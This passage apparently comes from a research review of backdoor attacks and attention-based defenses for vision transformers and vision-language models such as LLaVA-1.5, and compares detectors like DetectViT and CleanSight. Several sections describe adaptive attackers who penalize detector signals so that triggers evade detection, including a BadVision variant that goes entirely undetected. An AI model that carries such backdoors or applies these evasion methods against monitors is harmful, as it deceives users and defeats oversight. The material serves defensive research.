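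The main tests covered two image classifiers, a CLIP image encoder, and the encoder of LLaVA-1.5, a language model that answers questions about images. The BadCLIP attack makes CLIP label images as bananas, and BadVision makes LLaVA describe a plane that isn't there. Huang and colleagues compared DetectViT with several other detectors, including Doan and colleagues' dropping and shuffling defense. Each cell gives the detection rate followed by the false alarm rate.

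| Attack | Model | Trigger | DetectViT | Dropping and shuffling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadViT | DeiT-T | One optimized image patch | 100% / 1.6% | 90.6% / 18.4% |
| TrojViT | DeiT-S | Several optimized image patches | 90.8% / 5.9% | 87.6% / 21.4% |
| BadCLIP | CLIP ViT-B/32 | One optimized image patch | 100% / 0.2% | 87.0% / 26.8% |
| BadVision | LLaVA-1.5 encoder | Faint pattern over the whole image | 96.0% / 3.0% | Not applicable |

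Doan and colleagues' method, which drops and shuffles patches, did much better here than in the other retests on transformers. Its false alarm rates were close to the 20% expected when both tests are active. The method needs class labels, so it cannot run on LLaVA's free-form captions. It also took 0.67 seconds per image on the BadViT model, compared with 0.012 seconds for DetectViT, which uses attention weights that the model already computes.

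As expected, the two scores caught different attacks. Consistency alone caught all BadViT and BadCLIP images but none of the BadVision images, which the entropy score caught 96% of the time. In the layer with the strongest signal, average consistency was 1.000 for BadViT images and 0.840 for clean ones. For TrojViT the values were closer, at 0.982 and 0.932. The heads therefore overlap a good deal on clean images too, at least in that layer, so a weaker trigger might not stand out.

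The false alarm rates depend on the calibration images. A three-standard-deviation threshold should flag roughly 0.1% of clean images per score if the scores follow a bell curve and the calibration images resemble the test images. The main results used calibration images from iNaturalist, a collection of animal and plant photographs. Calibrating on 128 food photographs instead raised the false alarm rate from 1.6% to 9.4% for BadViT and from 0.2% to 8.5% for BadCLIP, but hardly changed the detection rates.

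DetectViT detected five further attacks at rates of 93% to 99%, with false alarm rates of 0.6% to 7.1%. One of them, DRUPE, uses a patch trigger but is designed to make the encoder's outputs for triggered images resemble those for clean ones. DetectViT detected it almost entirely through the entropy score, so a trigger's appearance does not determine which kind of capture occurs.

These nine tests all used attacks that optimize their triggers (BadViT, BadCLIP or TrojViT), and none used ordinary BadNets poisoning. In Wang and colleagues' measurements, the BadNets patch changed attention much less than BadViT's or TrojViT's did, so DetectViT's near-perfect results may not carry over to a white-square trigger. DetectViT also needs a class token, so it cannot run on LeViT or other models that average their final tokens.

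### Attackers who penalize the warning signs

Huang and colleagues also tested attackers who know about DetectViT and add its scores to the training objective as penalties. Performance on clean images is measured by accuracy for the first two attacks and by a caption-quality score for BadVision.

| Attack | Penalized score | Detection rate | Attack success | Performance on clean images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
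| BadViT | None | 100% | 100% | 83.0 |
| BadViT | Consistency | 100% | 99.8% | 81.7 |
| BadViT | Both | 100% | 100% | 40.7 |
| BadCLIP | None | 100% | 99.99% | 61.4 |
| BadCLIP | Consistency | 100% | 99.96% | 61.1 |
| BadCLIP | Both | 0.3% | 14.9% | 61.4 |
| BadVision | None | 96% | 99% | 85.4 |
| BadVision | Entropy variance | 0% | 35% | 85.2 |
| BadVision | Both | 0% | 11% | 83.0 |

Penalizing consistency made the heads' entropies differ more, and the second score then detected the attack. When the BadViT attacker penalized both scores, the model lost half its clean accuracy, which a user would notice.

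When Huang and colleagues added a penalty on entropy variance to BadVision, the attack still succeeded 35% of the time, captions of clean images were almost as good as before, and DetectViT detected none of the triggered images. This contradicts their conclusion that an attacker cannot suppress the two signals without destroying the attack. A 35% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can try several images. The test covered only 100 triggered images, but the drop from 96% detection is far too large to be chance. BadCLIP's 14.9% is also well above the 0.1% expected if a model chose at random among 1,000 classes.

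No penalty changed TrojViT's results, because its attacker never retrains the encoder. The attacker could instead apply the penalties while optimizing the trigger pattern, but Huang and colleagues did not try this.

### Removing image tokens in vision-language models

In a vision-language model, attention can also shift between the image and the text. An image encoder produces the image tokens, a small adapter translates them into a form the language model can use, and the language model processes them together with the user's question. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies backdoors in the adapter. The attacker fine-tunes only the adapter or similar small add-on weights, because a user could detect changes to the published encoder and language model by comparing them with the official files.

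They found that a trigger draws the language model's attention away from the question and toward the image tokens. When they gave all image tokens equal weight in the language model's attention, the backdoor stopped working even though the trigger was still in the picture. This kind of causal test has not yet been done for attention heads in image classifiers.

Their defense, CleanSight, computes a ratio for every head in three middle layers of the language model (layers 10 to 12 in LLaVA-1.5-7B):

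r = (attention on image tokens) / (attention on question tokens)

The attention here comes from the token the model is using to generate its next word. CleanSight compares the ratios with their averages μ and standard deviations σ over 200 clean examples:

d = √( Σ_k ((r_k − μ_k) / σ_k)² )

If d exceeds the 99th percentile for clean examples, the defense blocks the image tokens that receive unusually high attention from any head. It adds a large negative number to their attention scores in all later layers, which reduces their weight almost to zero.

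CleanSight reduced attack success from at least 92% to below 5% across four datasets and six attacks, including a patch, a blended picture and warping. Performance on clean inputs usually changed by no more than a few points. The defense also worked on other models, including four sizes of Qwen3-VL, where success fell from 100% to zero for all three attacks tested. Defenses that altered the pixels did much worse in most cases.

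The choice of tokens to remove mattered. When Zhang and colleagues removed 90% of the image tokens at random, the patch attack still succeeded 100% of the time. If only the nine tokens under a patch carried the trigger, random removal would delete all of them 39% of the time, and the success rate should have fallen to about 61%. The encoder's self-attention probably copies information about the trigger into other image tokens before the language model receives them.

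Selective removal may also delete far more than the trigger. The default threshold marks any token that receives more than 0.0001 of a head's attention. LLaVA-1.5 has 576 image tokens, and if they shared a tenth of the attention equally, each would receive 0.00017 and exceed the threshold. When CleanSight removed tokens from every input without first checking for a trigger, the BadNets model's score on clean questions fell from about 63 to 52. Much of the protection for clean performance therefore comes from the detector.

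### Whether a backdoor can hide its effect on attention

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of evading CleanSight: keeping the ratios close to clean values, penalizing the distance d directly, and pushing attention over the image tokens toward an even spread. They tried each with a patch, a blended picture and a trigger that differs between images. CleanSight still detected 92% to 100% of triggered inputs and reduced attack success to at most 7.4%. They argue that the backdoor has to redirect attention to work, so no attacker can fully conceal the shift without destroying the backdoor.

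The experiment doesn't show what happens to a backdoor once the shift is gone, because the penalties mostly failed to hide the shift. In eight of the nine combinations, the attack still succeeded at least 88% of the time before the defense was applied, and the shift remained easy to detect. In the other combination, penalizing d reduced the success of the image-dependent trigger to 52.7%, but CleanSight still detected 92% of its inputs.

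The attack in *PASTA* hardly changed the attention map, but this does not contradict the claim, because the two papers measure different kinds of attention. CleanSight compares the attention a language model gives to an image with the attention it gives to a written question, whereas *PASTA* maps how an image classifier distributes attention among image patches. A classifier has no question from which a trigger could take attention.

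The attacker also has more control in *PASTA*, training the whole transformer and the trigger together. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the attacker controls mainly the adapter and must work with a language model whose attention weights are fixed. That should make the shift harder to hide, so the failure of three penalties is weak evidence that an attacker who controls everything would also fail.

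*PASTA* averages the heads before combining the layers, so individual heads could change while its map stays the same. Suppose two heads each give half their weight to one patch and spread the other half evenly over the rest. If a trigger makes the first head give all its weight to that patch and the second spread all its weight evenly over the rest, the average doesn't change. The two heads' entropies, which were equal before, become 0 and 5.3, and DetectViT would register a large variance.

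Running DetectViT on the *PASTA* models would show whether this happens, and ViT-Base has the class token that DetectViT needs. If the detection rate stayed near the false alarm rate while the attack succeeded almost every time, the claim that triggers always leave a trace between heads would be wrong. BadVision's 35% success with no detections suggests that an attacker can give up some success to avoid detection.

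Triggers designed not to show up in the attention map may be more vulnerable to simpler defenses. In *PASTA*, a Gaussian filter, which blurs the image slightly, reduced the success of a single faint trigger from 100% to 27.5% on CIFAR-10 and to 1.2% on ten ImageNet classes. Clean accuracy fell by about one point at most. With ten copies of the trigger, success after blurring was 82.2% on CIFAR-10 but only 4.5% on the ImageNet classes. A conspicuous white square would survive this filter much better, but blocking had removed most of its effect.

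### Convolutional counterparts

Defenders used the same idea on convolutional networks before transformers became common. *Februus* removes the region that Grad-CAM highlights, then uses a generative network to fill in what was probably there, because removal alone can reduce accuracy by as much as 10%. The defender can train that network on unlabeled photographs. With the region filled in, *Februus* reduced attack success from 100% to nearly zero on four datasets without losing clean accuracy, and it handled triggers covering up to a quarter of the image.

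SentiNet, the detector by Chou and colleagues, pastes the suspicious region onto other photographs, then repeats the test with random noise of the same shape. The second test helps identify large, harmless regions that change many predictions simply by hiding the objects. On average across poisoned networks, trojaned networks and adversarial patches, SentiNet detected 96.2% of attacks and raised false alarms on 4.6% of clean images.

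These results make it unlikely that blocking fails on convolutional networks in general. Blocking probably failed on the ResNets of Subramanya and colleagues because that experiment used a hidden trigger and frozen layers.

Transformers still have practical advantages over ResNets. A transformer can drop a token and let the softmax redistribute its attention, whereas a ResNet needs a complete grid and must process whatever replaces the missing region. Transformers also lose less accuracy when a region is missing, and their attention weights are available with almost no extra computation. DetectViT's comparison of heads has no direct equivalent in a ResNet, although a defender could try comparing where different groups of filters respond.

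An experimenter could separate these advantages from any difference in the backdoor itself by fine-tuning all layers of ViT-Base and ResNet-50 on the same visible patch and then applying blocking to both. Grad-CAM would probably locate the trigger in ResNet-50, and attack success should fall sharply in both models. ResNet-50 would probably still lose more clean accuracy, unless the defender restored the covered region as *Februus* does.
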